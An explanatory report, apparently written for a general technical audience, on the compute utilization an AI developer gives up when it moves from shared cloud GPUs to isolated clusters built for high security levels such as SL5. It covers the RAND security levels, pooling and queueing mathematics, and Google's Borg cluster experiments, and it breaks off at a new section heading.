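# Utilization lost when AI computing moves from shared clouds to dedicated secure clusters

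## What does an AI developer give up when it leaves the shared cloud?

Companies train and run large AI models on clusters of thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do the arithmetic, linked by fast networks inside data centers. Many of these companies rent their machines from cloud providers, which share one stock of hardware among a large number of customers. Utilization is the share of a cluster's capacity that does work. Sharing tends to raise it because busy customers can use machines that others would leave idle.

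Security rules can end that sharing. A trained model's abilities are stored in its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. A developer that wants to protect its weights from a large state's intelligence services will probably have to move the work onto machines that nobody else can use or reach. Some of those machines will sit idle at times when they would have been in use in a shared cloud, so the developer needs more machines for the same output.

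When a developer's experiment ends at midnight in a shared cloud, the developer can release the GPU. The provider can then give it to a customer in another time zone, or sell the time at a discount to someone who accepts that the provider may take the machine back. If the GPU breaks, the provider moves the next job to a spare from a stock that it keeps for all its customers. In an isolated cluster, the GPU has only one possible user and sits idle whenever that user has nothing in the queue. If it breaks, the replacement has to come from spares that were bought in advance and stored inside the security perimeter.

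A developer that leaves the shared cloud could lose four savings. Pooling, or statistical multiplexing, means serving several varying demands from one stock of machines. Because the demands do not all peak at once, the stock can be smaller than the sum of their peaks. Burst capacity means extra machines that a developer rents for a short peak and then returns. Spot capacity is otherwise idle machine time that a provider sells at a discount and can take back at short notice. Shared spares are working machines kept ready to replace failed ones. A provider with a hundred customers does not need a hundred separate stocks of spares, because the customers' machines rarely all fail in the same week.

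### The layers of utilization

The word "utilization" covers several measures, so two engineers can correctly quote figures of 95 percent and 40 percent for the same cluster.

Availability is the share of installed machine-hours in which the hardware is up and the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to machines, can use it. The allocation rate is the share of those available GPU-hours that the scheduler has assigned to some job, whether or not the GPU is busy. Device activity is the share of time in which an allocated GPU's processing units are active, according to the chip's own counters. Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) compares the arithmetic that a model needs with what the chips could have done at peak speed in the same time. (A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers.)

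These measures fit into one identity:

useful output = installed capacity × availability × allocation rate × efficiency while allocated

The last factor covers everything that happens after a job receives its GPUs, including both device activity and MFU. MFU can be used for the whole factor if it is measured over all of the job's allocated hours, including restarts, but it will be too high if it is measured only while training runs smoothly.

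A research cluster that labs and courses share at the University of Chicago provides figures for the first two factors. In mid-2026 its *Utilization* page listed availability of 94.6 percent for the year to date and an allocation rate of 77.7 percent. Multiplying the two gives 73.5 percent, the share of installed GPU-hours that the cluster delivered. It had delivered about 810,000 GPU-hours by then, which implies about 1.1 million installed. It lost roughly 60,000 hours to breakdowns and maintenance and roughly 230,000, about four times as many, to machines that were up but had no job.

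The operators cannot measure the last factor in the identity, efficiency while allocated. The University of Chicago's *Methodology* notes explain that the scheduler records which GPUs a job holds, but not whether they are busy. A job that holds eight GPUs and uses one looks the same in the records as a job that uses all eight. If efficiency while allocated were 40 percent, a figure chosen only for illustration, useful output would be 0.946 × 0.777 × 0.40, or 29 percent of what the installed chips could do at peak.

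If the same cluster moves behind a security perimeter, and availability drops to 92 percent and the allocation rate to 65 percent (both figures are invented), useful output falls to 24 percent of peak. The developer has lost 19 percent of its former output and must install 23 percent more machines to get it back. The second percentage is larger because it is measured against the reduced output, and the two are easy to confuse when comparing estimates of the losses from isolation. The MFU of 40 percent does not affect either percentage because it is the same before and after the move and cancels out.

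Isolation mainly affects availability and the allocation rate. Availability falls if repairs take longer, for instance because a technician needs an escort. The allocation rate falls because fewer kinds of work can fill idle time, and because the developer has to own machines for peak demand that it could otherwise have rented. Spare machines that are powered and connected also lower the allocation rate, because they count as available but sit idle.

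A chip with a low MFU, by contrast, can be in use for the whole hour. When it runs a language model, it spends part of its time waiting for numbers to arrive from memory or from other chips, so it may do less than half the arithmetic listed on its data sheet. Another customer could not rent that unused capacity because the machine already has a job, so a developer does not lose it by moving to an isolated cluster. Low device activity can mean that chips are idle. The job with eight GPUs and work for one leaves seven free, and a strict scheduler could reclaim them in either a shared or an isolated cluster.

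In *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (2025), Google's engineers similarly split the efficiency of the company's own AI chips, called TPUs, into three terms that they multiply together: scheduling goodput, runtime goodput and program goodput. Scheduling goodput is the share of the fleet's total chip-time in which jobs have all the chips they need at once, so it roughly combines availability and the allocation rate. Runtime goodput is the share of that time in which jobs make progress that they keep, rather than starting up, loading programs or waiting for data. Program goodput is the efficiency of the program itself.

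Google's measure is stricter than an ordinary allocation count because it requires all of a job's chips to be available at once. A training job that needs 1,000 chips and has 990 makes no progress, though a scheduler would count 990 chips as in use. Isolation can also affect the third factor of the identity, mainly through such shortfalls. If one machine fails and no spare is available, the job's other machines stay allocated while they wait. The engineers also found that the share of very large jobs in Google's internal fleet grew over a single year, so each such wait leaves more chips idle on average.

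Idle machines are not always waste. According to the same paper, Google's operators may deliberately leave some machines underused so that urgent jobs can start quickly. Shared fleets therefore also have headroom, or capacity above average demand. A developer's loss from isolation is the difference between the headroom it needs alone and its share of the headroom that a large pool needs.

### Multi-tenant, dedicated and isolated clusters

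How much a developer gives up depends on the kind of cluster it starts with. A multi-tenant cluster serves several customers or organizations from the same hardware. They may share a machine or use it in turn. A dedicated, or single-tenant, cluster serves one organization, which may own or lease it. An isolated cluster is a dedicated cluster whose security rules also restrict moving work or machines across its boundary.

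A developer that leases an entire cluster from a cloud provider for several years already has a dedicated cluster. Other customers' jobs don't run on its idle GPUs unless the lease allows it. But the developer can still rent a few thousand more GPUs elsewhere for a month and copy its model onto them, or send overflow work to another site. Depending on the contract, the provider may also replace a failed server from a regional stock, or take back part of the cluster and resell it. Isolating the cluster removes or slows all of these options.

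Comparing an isolated cluster with the public cloud will overstate the utilization lost to security rules if the developer had already stopped renting by the hour, because much of the loss happened before any security rule applied. The comparison is fair for a developer that still rents by the hour.

A large developer also shares machines among its own workloads. It trains new models, runs thousands of small experiments and answers customers' questions, and these demands do not all peak at the same time. On a dedicated fleet, the machines that answer customers by day can run experiments by night. The developer can keep sharing machines this way if the secure perimeter surrounds the whole company, but if it surrounds only one kind of work, machines can't be shared between that work and the rest.

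### The security levels and what each still allows a developer to share

*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organization RAND (2024), defines the five security levels, SL1 to SL5, that developers and governments now refer to. Each level is based on the strength of the attacker that a system should withstand, and the report lists measures that would probably be enough to reach it. The levels are cumulative, so a developer at SL4 also carries out everything in the first three. Several of the measures directly affect who may share hardware.

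| Level | Attacker the system should withstand | What RAND's benchmark still lets a developer share |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Ordinary cloud machines, alongside other customers |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Ordinary cloud machines, with tighter control of access |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | The provider's data center, but no machine that holds weights |
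| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | At most the building: the hardware needs at least its own room |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | No network, apart from links that production cannot do without |

Starting at SL3, two levels below the top, RAND asks that devices holding weights, or the keys that protect them, have no other tenant, and that the cloud network carry only sensitive data. Burst capacity also becomes harder to use at SL3, because each new full copy of the weights, such as one for a new data center, needs approval from several people, including a senior executive. A developer that opens one site a year can manage this, but the approval process is a poor fit for renting machines for a few days at a time.

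At SL4, the weights may be kept only in protected setups, from a single device to a whole data center, with hardware limits on how fast data can leave. RAND's team suspected that standard cloud service could not meet these requirements, though a more specialized service might.

A speaker from the SL5 project, in an undated talk titled *Security*, estimated that most developers of the most capable models were finishing SL2 or settling into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4. No company publishes its level, so this is one informed guess. If it is about right, the leading developers are close to the level at which they stop sharing machines that hold weights, and in moving to SL5 they would mainly lose the freedom to shift work and hardware around.

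### The rules that end sharing at SL5

The most detailed account of what SL5 would require is a draft, version 0.1 of the SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026). It supplements an existing US government catalog of security controls and covers only the measures that take years to prepare. The task force is a nonprofit effort that brings together engineers, security staff from AI developers and data center operators. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, it aims to let American developers switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to do so.

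The draft has two nested zones. The outer zone, the SL5 Network, holds model development, training and internal use. The inner zone consists of weight enclaves, which contain the protected weights and every system with direct access to them. Four of the rules affect utilization most.

The SL5 Network is not allowed to connect to any outside network. This rule alone removes two of the four savings. The developer cannot extend a protected job onto rented machines in a public cloud, and it cannot sell its idle hours because no buyer can reach the machines. It can still rent outside capacity for work that needs no protection.

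The network also may not contain any publicly accessible component. A public chatbot or programming interface therefore has to run somewhere else, and its GPUs cannot be used for protected training at night, when customers are asleep. This splits the company's own pool of GPUs. Thiergart and colleagues consider a developer that is close to automating AI research, and they expect it to get more of a model's value from internal research than from customers. The split would hurt a company much more if it still depended on sales of the same protected model.

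Each weight enclave must sit in a single physical facility, with no direct network connection to another enclave. Data can leave an enclave only through hardware that caps the transfer rate, and anything too large for the cap must travel on encrypted physical media. The draft doesn't specify the cap, but RAND's SL5 benchmark allows 50 gigabytes a month to leave an isolated network by all routes together, with an exception for weights inside special tamper-proof devices. At that rate, moving one terabyte of weights out would take twenty months. A half-finished training run therefore can't move to idle GPUs at another site, as it might between two ordinary data centers.

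For training, two enclaves are two separate pools of machines. Thiergart and colleagues concede that training across several sites may be infeasible under this rule, and they raise the possibility of couriers carrying each day's updates between sites on physical media. The work of answering queries looks easier to balance. The draft permits requests to enter an enclave through a controlled interface, so if two enclaves hold copies of the same model, the wider SL5 Network could presumably send each request to whichever has free machines. Thiergart and colleagues do not discuss this case.

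Finally, staff must test and cryptographically sign every program before it can run inside an enclave, and the draft bans interactive coding there. In an ordinary cluster, operators fill gaps with backfill, meaning low-priority jobs that give way when urgent work arrives. An enclave can use backfill too, but only from programs that have already passed the tests, so a researcher with a new idea cannot immediately try it on an idle GPU.

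Rules on hardware add to these. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to inspect critical components before first use and to test a sample of each batch of AI chips before accepting it, so an enclave that runs out of spares cannot simply borrow a server from a nearby cloud provider.

The outer zone is much looser, which limits the loss. The SL5 Network may span several sites with encrypted links between them. Models can write and run their own research experiments there, in confined environments, with code that no human has fully reviewed. Less sensitive models may also run there. All of this work can share one pool, as long as it does not need direct access to the weights. A company's total loss therefore depends heavily on how much of its computing must happen inside enclaves. That share may be large, because it includes both training and running the protected models.

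### Where the rules came from and how settled they are

Most of these rules derive directly from the 2024 report. RAND's SL5 benchmark already required weights to be kept in a completely isolated network, and its SL4 benchmark required hardware limits on outgoing data and a list of permitted programs. RAND allowed outside connections for uses critical to production, and expected developers to serve the public from tamper-proof devices that nobody had yet built, but the 2026 draft forbids all outside connections to the SL5 Network. A developer that followed RAND's version could keep customer traffic and internal work closer together than one that followed the draft.

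RAND also put security ahead of uptime at SL5. Staff may not plug an outside device into the isolated network, even to diagnose a fault that has stopped production. Some outages will therefore last longer than they would elsewhere, which reduces availability and with it utilization.

The experts RAND interviewed agreed closely on SL1 and SL2 but much less on the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. The most controversial measures were those that would greatly reduce productivity. Isolation is one of them, so whether it justifies leaving machines idle is still open to dispute among specialists.

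In 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach for the time being, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that developers can now use proven technology to build SL5 facilities for running finished models. These are purpose-built sites, which suggests a further separation between the machines that run models and the machines that train them. Another RAND publication, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), extends the five levels from weights to research know-how. At the higher levels it calls for isolated facilities and barriers between research areas. If developers adopted those measures, the loose outer zone of the SL5 draft would also split into smaller pools.

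Government work is at an early stage. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) is a first public draft written for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. The law firm Wiley, in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), describes it as a response to the Trump administration's call for technical standards for high-security AI data centers. Thiergart presented the SL5 draft at a NIST workshop in July 2026, alongside a talk on a separate RAND standard for SL3 (NIST, 2026).

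Thiergart and colleagues give no figure for utilization in version 0.1, which they expect to revise substantially. Their open questions include whether a weight enclave needs its own rack, room or building, and what backup to provide for the encryption devices on the links between sites. These devices cut the connection when they fail, so each failure would leave one site unable to reach the others, however many of its GPUs were working.

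## How much capacity does pooling save in theory?

Every separate pool that security rules create needs its own spare capacity, because it cannot borrow machines from other pools when demand peaks. The amount of extra hardware needed follows from fairly simple statistics, most of which operations researchers worked out for warehouses and telephone lines decades before companies rented GPUs.

Suppose a developer needs m GPUs on average, and its demand has a standard deviation of s, a measure of how far demand typically strays from the average. If demand follows the bell-shaped normal distribution, the capacity that covers it for a chosen share of the time is

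capacity = m + z·s

The multiplier z depends only on the chosen share of the time. It is 1.282 for 90 percent and 2.326 for 99 percent. The term z·s is the headroom.

Now let n developers, each with the same m and s, use one stock of machines. Their average demands add up to n·m, but the standard deviations do not add up in this way. If the demands are independent, meaning that one developer's busy hour gives no clue about another's, the variances add up instead. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation.) The total variance is n·s², and its square root is √n·s, so

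pooled capacity = n·m + z·√n·s

Headroom per developer is therefore z·s/√n. When four developers share capacity, each needs half as much headroom as one developer alone, and with a hundred, each needs a tenth as much.

### Ten tenants, separate and pooled

Suppose ten tenants each need 1,000 GPUs on average, with a standard deviation of 300, and each wants enough GPUs to meet its demand 99 percent of the time. Alone, each must install 1,000 + 2.326 × 300, or about 1,698 GPUs, for a total of about 16,980. If they share a pool and their demands are independent, the standard deviation of total demand is 300 × √10, or about 949. The headroom above average demand then shrinks to about 2,210 GPUs, and the total to about 12,210.

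If every installed machine works, the allocation rate is average demand divided by capacity. It rises from 59 percent to 82 percent. The table also includes two cases in which the tenants' demands tend to rise together.

| Arrangement | GPUs installed | Headroom | Allocation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten separate clusters | 16,980 | 6,980 | 59% |
| One pool, correlation of 0.5 between tenants | 15,180 | 5,180 | 66% |
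| One pool, correlation of 0.1 | 13,040 | 3,040 | 77% |
| One pool, independent tenants | 12,210 | 2,210 | 82% |

Pooling the ten independent tenants saves 28 percent of the hardware. If all ten later move into their own clusters, they need 39 percent more machines than the pool had.

If only one tenant leaves, the nine that stay still need about 11,095 GPUs, so the provider can free only about 1,115. The departing tenant has to install about 1,700, so the total stock grows by about 585 GPUs. Most of this increase falls on the departing tenant, but some falls on the other nine because they now share their headroom among fewer users.

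With a 99 percent target, each of ten separate clusters runs short 1 percent of the time. These shortages happen at different times, so at any moment there is nearly a 10 percent chance that at least one tenant is short of machines. The pool runs short only 1 percent of the time, but a shortage there affects every tenant at once, and somebody has to decide whose jobs wait.

Eppen's classic paper on this saving, *Effects of Centralization on Expected Costs in a Multi-Location Newsboy Problem* (1979), is about a seller who must choose how much of a good to stock before knowing the demand. The seller loses money on each unsold unit and on each unit of demand that the stock cannot meet. Eppen found that these costs are higher in total with separate stocks at several locations than with one central stock. If the locations' demands are identical and uncorrelated, the cost with a central stock grows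 with the square root of the number of locations. For ten locations it is 3.2 times the cost for one location, instead of ten times. The headroom in the table also shrinks by a factor of 3.2, from 6,980 to 2,210.

The newsboy problem also gives a way to choose z. In the standard solution, the best stock covers demand with a probability of p/(p + h), where p is the cost of a missing unit and h the cost of an idle one. A 99 percent target is therefore right for a developer that loses 99 times as much from an hour without a needed GPU as from an hour with an idle one. A developer with patient users would pick a lower target, hold less headroom, and lose less by leaving a pool. At a 90 percent target, the ten tenants need about 13,850 GPUs in separate clusters and 11,220 in a shared pool, so separating them takes 23 percent more hardware, compared with 39 percent more at the 99 percent target.

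### When the peaks coincide

Correlation measures how closely two demands move together, from −1 (one rises exactly as the other falls) through 0 (no linear relationship) to 1 (they rise and fall in step). If every pair of tenants has the same correlation ρ, the variance of their total demand is

variance = n·s²·[1 + (n − 1)·ρ]

With ten tenants and a correlation of 0.5, the bracket equals 5.5. The standard deviation of the total is then 300 × √55, or about 2,225 GPUs, which gives the 15,180 in the table. With a correlation of 1, the bracket equals n and the standard deviations add, so pooling saves nothing.

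Correlation also limits the gain from adding tenants. As n grows, headroom per tenant falls toward z·s·√ρ instead of zero. At a correlation of 0.5, a pool with infinitely many tenants would reach an allocation rate of 67 percent, one percentage point above the ten-tenant pool. A pool of correlated tenants can never do better than a pool of 1/ρ independent ones, which is ten tenants at a correlation of 0.1 and two at 0.5.

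A cloud provider with thousands of customers may therefore save much less capacity through pooling than expected from its customer count, if most of the demand for its GPUs comes from AI companies that are busy at the same time. Demand would tend to peak together among companies that rush to respond to each other's releases, or whose researchers work toward the same conference deadlines.

Pooling saves more when tenants' demands are negatively correlated. If two tenants' demands have a correlation of −0.5, their combined standard deviation is no larger than that of one tenant alone. Customers in opposite time zones can come close to this, and so can the daytime chatbot and nighttime experiments that the SL5 draft would keep on separate machines.

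### Waiting for a machine

The formulas so far compare demand with capacity at one moment. In practice, a job that finds no free GPU usually joins a queue, and its owner cares about how likely the job is to wait and for how long. The mathematics for calculating both comes from telephone engineering.

Smith and Whitt (1981), in *Resource Sharing for Efficiency in Traffic Systems*, give the example of two groups of telephone lines, one of 10 and one of 8. A caller can find every line in one group busy while lines in the other are idle. Merging them into one group of 18 prevents this. Engineers had long assumed that merging helps, and many thought it had been proved. Smith and Whitt found that it had not, and proved it both for systems that turn callers away and for systems that make them wait. The proofs require calls in both groups to have the same distribution of lengths.

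The gain from pooling can be very large when the separate groups are tiny. In *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems* (2017), van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart compare machines that each have their own queue with the same machines behind one shared queue. By their formulas, a job sent to one of ten separate machines, each busy 80 percent of the time, waits on average four times as long as a typical job takes to run. With a shared queue, it waits about a fifth of a job length, though the machines are just as busy.

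For larger clusters the standard tool is the Erlang C formula, named after the Danish engineer A. K. Erlang. It applies to jobs that arrive at random, need one machine each, and vary in length in a particular way (the exponential distribution, under which short jobs are common and long ones rare). Let c be the number of machines and a the load, meaning the number of machines that would be busy on average. If one job arrives per hour and jobs last ten hours on average, the load is 10. The chance that a new job has to wait is

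C = W / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c−1)! + W), where W = (aᶜ/c!) × c/(c − a)

Each term aᵏ/k! is proportional to the share of time when exactly k machines are busy. W is the corresponding term for the time when every machine is busy, with or without a queue. The formula therefore divides the time when no machine is free by the total time. The load must be smaller than the number of machines, or the queue grows forever.

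If jobs have a 10 percent chance of waiting in both clusters, the formula gives 15 machines for a small cluster with a load of 10 and 1,045 for a large one with a load of 1,000. The allocation rate is 67 percent in the small cluster and 96 percent in the large one. A hundred small clusters would need 1,500 machines to do the work that the large cluster does with 1,045.

This understates the large cluster's advantage, because jobs that have to wait also wait less time there. Their average wait is the average job length divided by c − a, the number of machines in excess of the load. With ten-hour jobs, that is two hours in the small cluster and about 13 minutes in the large one. If the operator's target were the average wait over all jobs instead of the chance of waiting, the large cluster could match the small one's service with about 1,020 machines.

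Planners rarely need the full formula, because a simple rule comes close to it:

machines = a + β·√a

This is called square-root staffing because call centers use it to decide how many agents to put on a shift. As the load grows, the chance of waiting settles at a level that depends only on β. For β = 1, van Leeuwaarden and colleagues report that ten machines can carry a load of 7.3 with a 27 percent chance of waiting, and 1,000 machines can carry a load of 969 with a 23 percent chance. A β of about 1.42 gives the 10 percent chance of waiting used above.

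The staffing rule is the same as the headroom formula, because with random arrivals and no limit on machines, the number of busy machines has a variance equal to its average, a, so its standard deviation is √a.

But random arrivals cause relatively little variation in demand. If jobs arrived independently and took one GPU each, a tenant with an average load of 1,000 GPUs would have a standard deviation of 32. Each of the ten tenants in the example has a standard deviation of 300, which is closer to what one would expect of a company whose researchers start hundreds of experiments together and then stop to read the results. To cover demand 99 percent of the time, a tenant needs about 1,074 GPUs under the random-arrival model and 1,698 in the example.

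Many studies of call centers, hospitals and similar services have found that demand varies more than random arrivals would explain, according to van Leeuwaarden and colleagues. They warn that the plain square-root rule then leaves the system short of capacity, and propose going back to setting capacity at mean demand plus a multiple of the measured standard deviation. Whitt (1992) similarly concludes in *Understanding the Efficiency of Multi-Server Service Systems* that the utilization an operator should aim for generally rises with the number of servers but falls when arrivals or job lengths vary more.

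Forecasting errors also increase the headroom needed. If a planner's estimate of a load of 1,000 has a standard error of 100, the combined standard deviation is √(100² + 1,000), or about 105, and the 99 percent target takes about 1,244 machines even if arrivals are purely random. A provider with many customers may find that some use less than forecast while others use more, but a single developer that misjudges how many experiments its next model needs has no other demand to offset the error.

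### Tenants that are already large

A large developer gains less from sharing a cloud than a small one does, because it already pools demand across its own projects. A company with 100 independent projects, each with the same demand as one of the ten tenants, would need 100,000 GPUs on average, with a standard deviation of 3,000. About 107,000 GPUs would cover its demand 99 percent of the time, giving it an allocation rate of 93 percent without any outside sharing. A pool of ten such companies would reach 98 percent. Splitting that pool into separate clusters would require about 5 percent more hardware, compared with 39 percent more for the ten small tenants.

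This depends on the projects being independent, and those inside one company often aren't. If the correlation between any two of them is just 0.1, because the whole company is working toward the same release, the company's standard deviation more than triples and its allocation rate drops to 81 percent. Pooling ten such companies would raise the rate to 93 percent if the companies were independent of each other. Size alone is therefore a poor predictor of what a developer would lose. A company with 100,000 GPUs and one big plan may gain as much from sharing as a much smaller company with many unrelated projects.

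A tenant's size relative to the rest of the pool also matters. If the company with 100 independent projects shares a pool with nine of the small tenants, all ten together need headroom of about 7,290 GPUs, compared with about 6,980 for the large company alone. The small tenants can rely almost entirely on headroom that the large company already needs for its own swings in demand. When the large company leaves, it takes nearly all of that headroom with it, and the small tenants have to provide their own.

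### Jobs that need thousands of GPUs at once

In the Erlang model a job can start as soon as any one machine is free, but a large training run needs all of its GPUs at once, which reduces the benefit of a big cluster. Wang, Xie and Harchol-Balter (2020), in *Zero Queueing for Multi-Server Jobs*, point out that if each job takes half of a cluster, the cluster behaves like a queue with two servers, however many machines it contains. Under the Erlang formula, keeping the chance of waiting to 10 percent limits a two-server queue to a load of 25 percent, compared with 96 percent for the cluster of 1,045 machines that ran small jobs.

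Developers would plan their training runs months ahead and start each one when the last ends, rather than leave three quarters of their GPUs idle to avoid a queue. But the calculation does show that the benefit of pooling depends on how many jobs fit into a cluster at once. A cluster of 16,000 GPUs has room for sixteen 1,000-GPU jobs.

Jobs of mixed sizes cause a further loss. Green (1981), in *Comparing Operating Characteristics of Queues in Which Customers Require a Random Number*, studied queues in which a customer cannot start until several servers are free. If the operator serves jobs strictly in order of arrival, a large job at the head of the queue waits until enough machines are free, and every job behind it waits too, including small jobs that would fit on the machines already free.

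Under this rule, Wang and colleagues prove that the queue doesn't grow indefinitely as long as the load is below 1 minus the largest job's share of the cluster. If the largest job takes a quarter of the machines, the result covers any load below 75 percent. Higher loads may also be sustainable, but the result doesn't guarantee it. They also derive an upper limit on the chance of waiting, which shrinks roughly with the square root of the largest job's share. Very large clusters therefore regain the usual advantage of pooling if their jobs don't grow along with them, but frontier training runs have tended to grow with the clusters.

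The average queue may be longest when small and large jobs bring in roughly equal amounts of work. *Multiserver-job Response Time under Multilevel Scaling* (Grosof and Ayhan, 2025) finds this for a cluster in which each job needs either one machine or all of them, and gives language model training as a practical case. At the same load relative to what the system can sustain, the queue is shorter when either kind of job predominates.

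Pooling can lengthen queues when large and small jobs share machines, because the small jobs must finish before a large one can start. Suppose 1,000 machines are each running a job that lasts one hour on average, with the random lengths that the Erlang model assumes, and a job arrives that needs all 1,000. If no other job may start first, the last small job finishes after about seven and a half hours on average. Each machine works for an average of only one hour in that time, so the machines are idle for 87 percent of it. A cluster that runs only one of the two kinds of job avoids this idle time, so merging a company that only trains huge models with one that only runs small experiments could lengthen the queue for both.

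Better scheduling recovers much of the loss. Green found that for many of these queues, some other order of service beats first come, first served on at least one measure, such as average wait. Modern operators use backfill, which runs small jobs in the gaps, or they save the state of small jobs and stop them when a large one is due. Grosof and Ayhan note that little theory exists for backfill, so its benefit has to be measured, as in Google's experiments on its Borg clusters.

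### Short jobs behind long ones

Smith and Whitt's proofs require the two systems to have the same distribution of job lengths because, they warn, merging may do harm when the distributions differ.

For example, suppose one machine handles jobs of about an hour, which arrive every two hours on average, and another handles jobs of about 1,000 hours, which arrive every 2,000 hours on average. Each machine is busy half the time, and a short job waits an hour on average. If the two machines instead share a single first-come, first-served queue, there is a one-in-three chance that a second long job arrives while the first is running. The two long jobs then occupy both machines for 500 hours on average, and about 250 short jobs queue behind them. The owner of the long jobs benefits from the merger, but the short jobs wait longer.

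In theory, pooling different kinds of jobs can make waiting arbitrarily worse. *Optimal Partition for a Multi-Type Queueing System* proves that, for some mixtures of jobs, splitting one queue into suitable smaller ones can reduce the total waiting cost by any factor. The problem mostly disappears in a pool of thousands of machines, because long jobs almost never occupy all of them at once. It returns when each long job takes a large block of the cluster, as a training run does.

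The two users can still share hardware. A provider that runs both kinds of job can give each kind its own queue and section of the cluster, then move the boundary between the sections as demand shifts. Isolated clusters also protect two companies from each other's long jobs, but nobody can shift capacity from one cluster to the other.

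## What have experiments on shared fleets measured?

The most direct way to measure how many extra machines separation requires is to count the machines a workload needs on a shared fleet, then count again after dividing it between separate clusters. Google has done this in simulation, using real workloads from its own data centers. Alibaba and Meta moved workloads in the opposite direction, from separate machines to shared ones, and published before-and-after figures. All three companies were trying to save money, and none of this work involved a security perimeter.

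### Google's separation experiments

Google runs nearly all of its software on Borg, a cluster manager that decides which job runs on which machine. Borg manages machines in groups called cells, and the median cell has about 10,000 machines. *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015) tested how many more machines Google would need if it divided the work in these cells.

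Average utilization is a poor guide to how many extra machines a divided workload needs, because some idle capacity is unusable. A machine may have free memory but no free processor cores, or a job may need hardware that only some machines have. The team therefore used a method it calls cell compaction. It loaded a snapshot of a real cell's jobs into a simulator that ran Borg's own scheduling code. The simulator removed machines at random, repacked the whole workload from scratch onto those that remained, and repeated this until the workload no longer fit. The last size that fit is the smallest cell that could run those jobs. Comparing this size for the shared and divided workloads gives the number of extra machines.

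The snapshots came from 15 cells, each with at least 5,000 machines, on an afternoon in October 2014. Because the result depends on which machines the simulator removes, the team ran each test 11 times and reported the 90th percentile. An operator who wants to be reasonably sure that the work will fit would plan for a worse-than-average result.

The first test separated production jobs from the rest. Production jobs are mostly services such as Gmail and web search, which have to respond quickly at all hours. The others are mostly batch jobs, which run for a few seconds to a few days and can usually wait. Giving each kind its own cell took 20 to 30 percent more machines in the median case, so each machine would do 17 to 23 percent less work.

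The extra machines are needed because production jobs reserve capacity for rare spikes and leave most of it unused the rest of the time. Borg estimates what each job will need, adds a safety margin, and lets batch jobs use the rest of the reservation. It can slow down or stop those batch jobs if the production job needs the capacity back. About 20 percent of the work in a median cell ran on this reclaimed capacity. In a cell that runs only production jobs, the capacity stays idle because there are no batch jobs to use it.

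This split roughly resembles the SL5 draft's separation of public services from protected training. However, a developer's internal users would also create urgent demand inside the perimeter, and batch jobs there could still use capacity those users leave idle.

The second test more closely resembles a company leaving a shared cloud. Most Borg cells have thousands of users. The team moved each large user into a private cell, first setting the threshold for "large" at 10 tebibytes (about 11 terabytes) of memory used by the user's jobs, and then at 100. Even with the higher threshold, Google would have needed 2 to 16 times as many cells and 20 to 150 percent more machines across the five cells tested. At the upper end, each machine would do 60 percent less work.

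All the large users leave at once in this test, so the extra machines include those the remaining users need because they no longer share with the large ones. If only one user left, the total number of extra machines would be smaller, as in the ten-tenant example.

A third test changed only the size of the cells. Verma and colleagues shuffled a cell's jobs and divided them among two, five or ten smaller cells, so that each received a similar mix. They report only that the smaller cells needed "significantly more machines", and they attribute this to fragmentation, in which free capacity is scattered in pieces too small for the next job. A developer that had to divide similar work among several enclaves would face the same problem, even if it never shared a machine with anyone else.

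### How far Borg's figures apply to AI clusters

These tests probably understate one part of the loss. Each simulation packs the jobs present at a single moment, so it misses the capacity saved when one user's busy hour is another's quiet hour, except where jobs have reserved capacity for their own spikes. The compacted cells also leave out the spare capacity that Google keeps for growth, sudden load and large failures, which private cells could not share with one another.

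But the tests covered CPUs, memory and disk, and CPU jobs can share machines much more easily than AI training can. Borg users can request a thousandth of a processor core at a time, and half of Google's machines were running nine or more tasks at once. A large training job takes whole GPUs, usually thousands of them, so it leaves few small pieces of spare capacity for other jobs to use. The 20 to 30 percent figure depends heavily on such spare capacity, so although it is reasonable evidence about a mix of customer services and batch jobs, it is weak evidence about a cluster that spends most of its time on one training run.

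Leaving a public cloud may recover some capacity. Cloud providers commonly sell machines in a few fixed sizes, so customers have to round up. When Verma and colleagues rounded production jobs' requests up to the next power of two, the median cell needed 30 to 50 percent more resources. A company with its own scheduler can avoid this rounding. The gain would be small for a developer that already rents whole GPU servers and fills them.

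Five years later, *Borg* (Tirmazi, Barker and colleagues, 2020) compared a month of logs from eight cells in 2019 with logs from one cell in 2011. By 2019, the limits jobs requested totaled well over 100 percent of the cells' capacity for both processors and memory. This overcommitment relied on jobs not all using their full limits at the same time, which is statistical multiplexing within a cell. It was fairly safe because production jobs used only about 30 percent of their allocated processor capacity and about 65 percent of their allocated memory.

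Overcommitting in this way let Google place more work on the same machines. An isolated developer could also overcommit its machines with its own jobs, but it would have to be more cautious if those jobs tended to get busy at the same time.

Even so, Tirmazi and colleagues call the average use of processors and memory "relatively low" and list the reasons as an open question. One of their guesses is disaster recovery, since a cell that must be ready to take over another cell's traffic almost instantly has to keep some machines idle on an ordinary day.

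The 2019 logs also contain an extreme mix of job sizes. The largest 1 percent of jobs used more than 99 percent of the processor time. Tirmazi and colleagues explain why this matters with a standard formula for a single machine that serves randomly arriving jobs in order:

average wait, in average job lengths = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (C² + 1)/2

Here ρ is the share of time the machine is busy, and C² is the variance of job lengths divided by the square of their average. The Erlang model in the previous section assumes a C² of 1, so the average wait for a machine that is busy half the time is one average job length. In the 2019 logs, C² for processor time was about 23,000, which would make the average wait for the same machine more than 11,000 average job lengths. Real cells have thousands of machines and much shorter waits. Still, Tirmazi and colleagues conclude that operators must give the small jobs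 priority or keep them away from the large ones.

### Aegaeon and the sharing of GPUs between models

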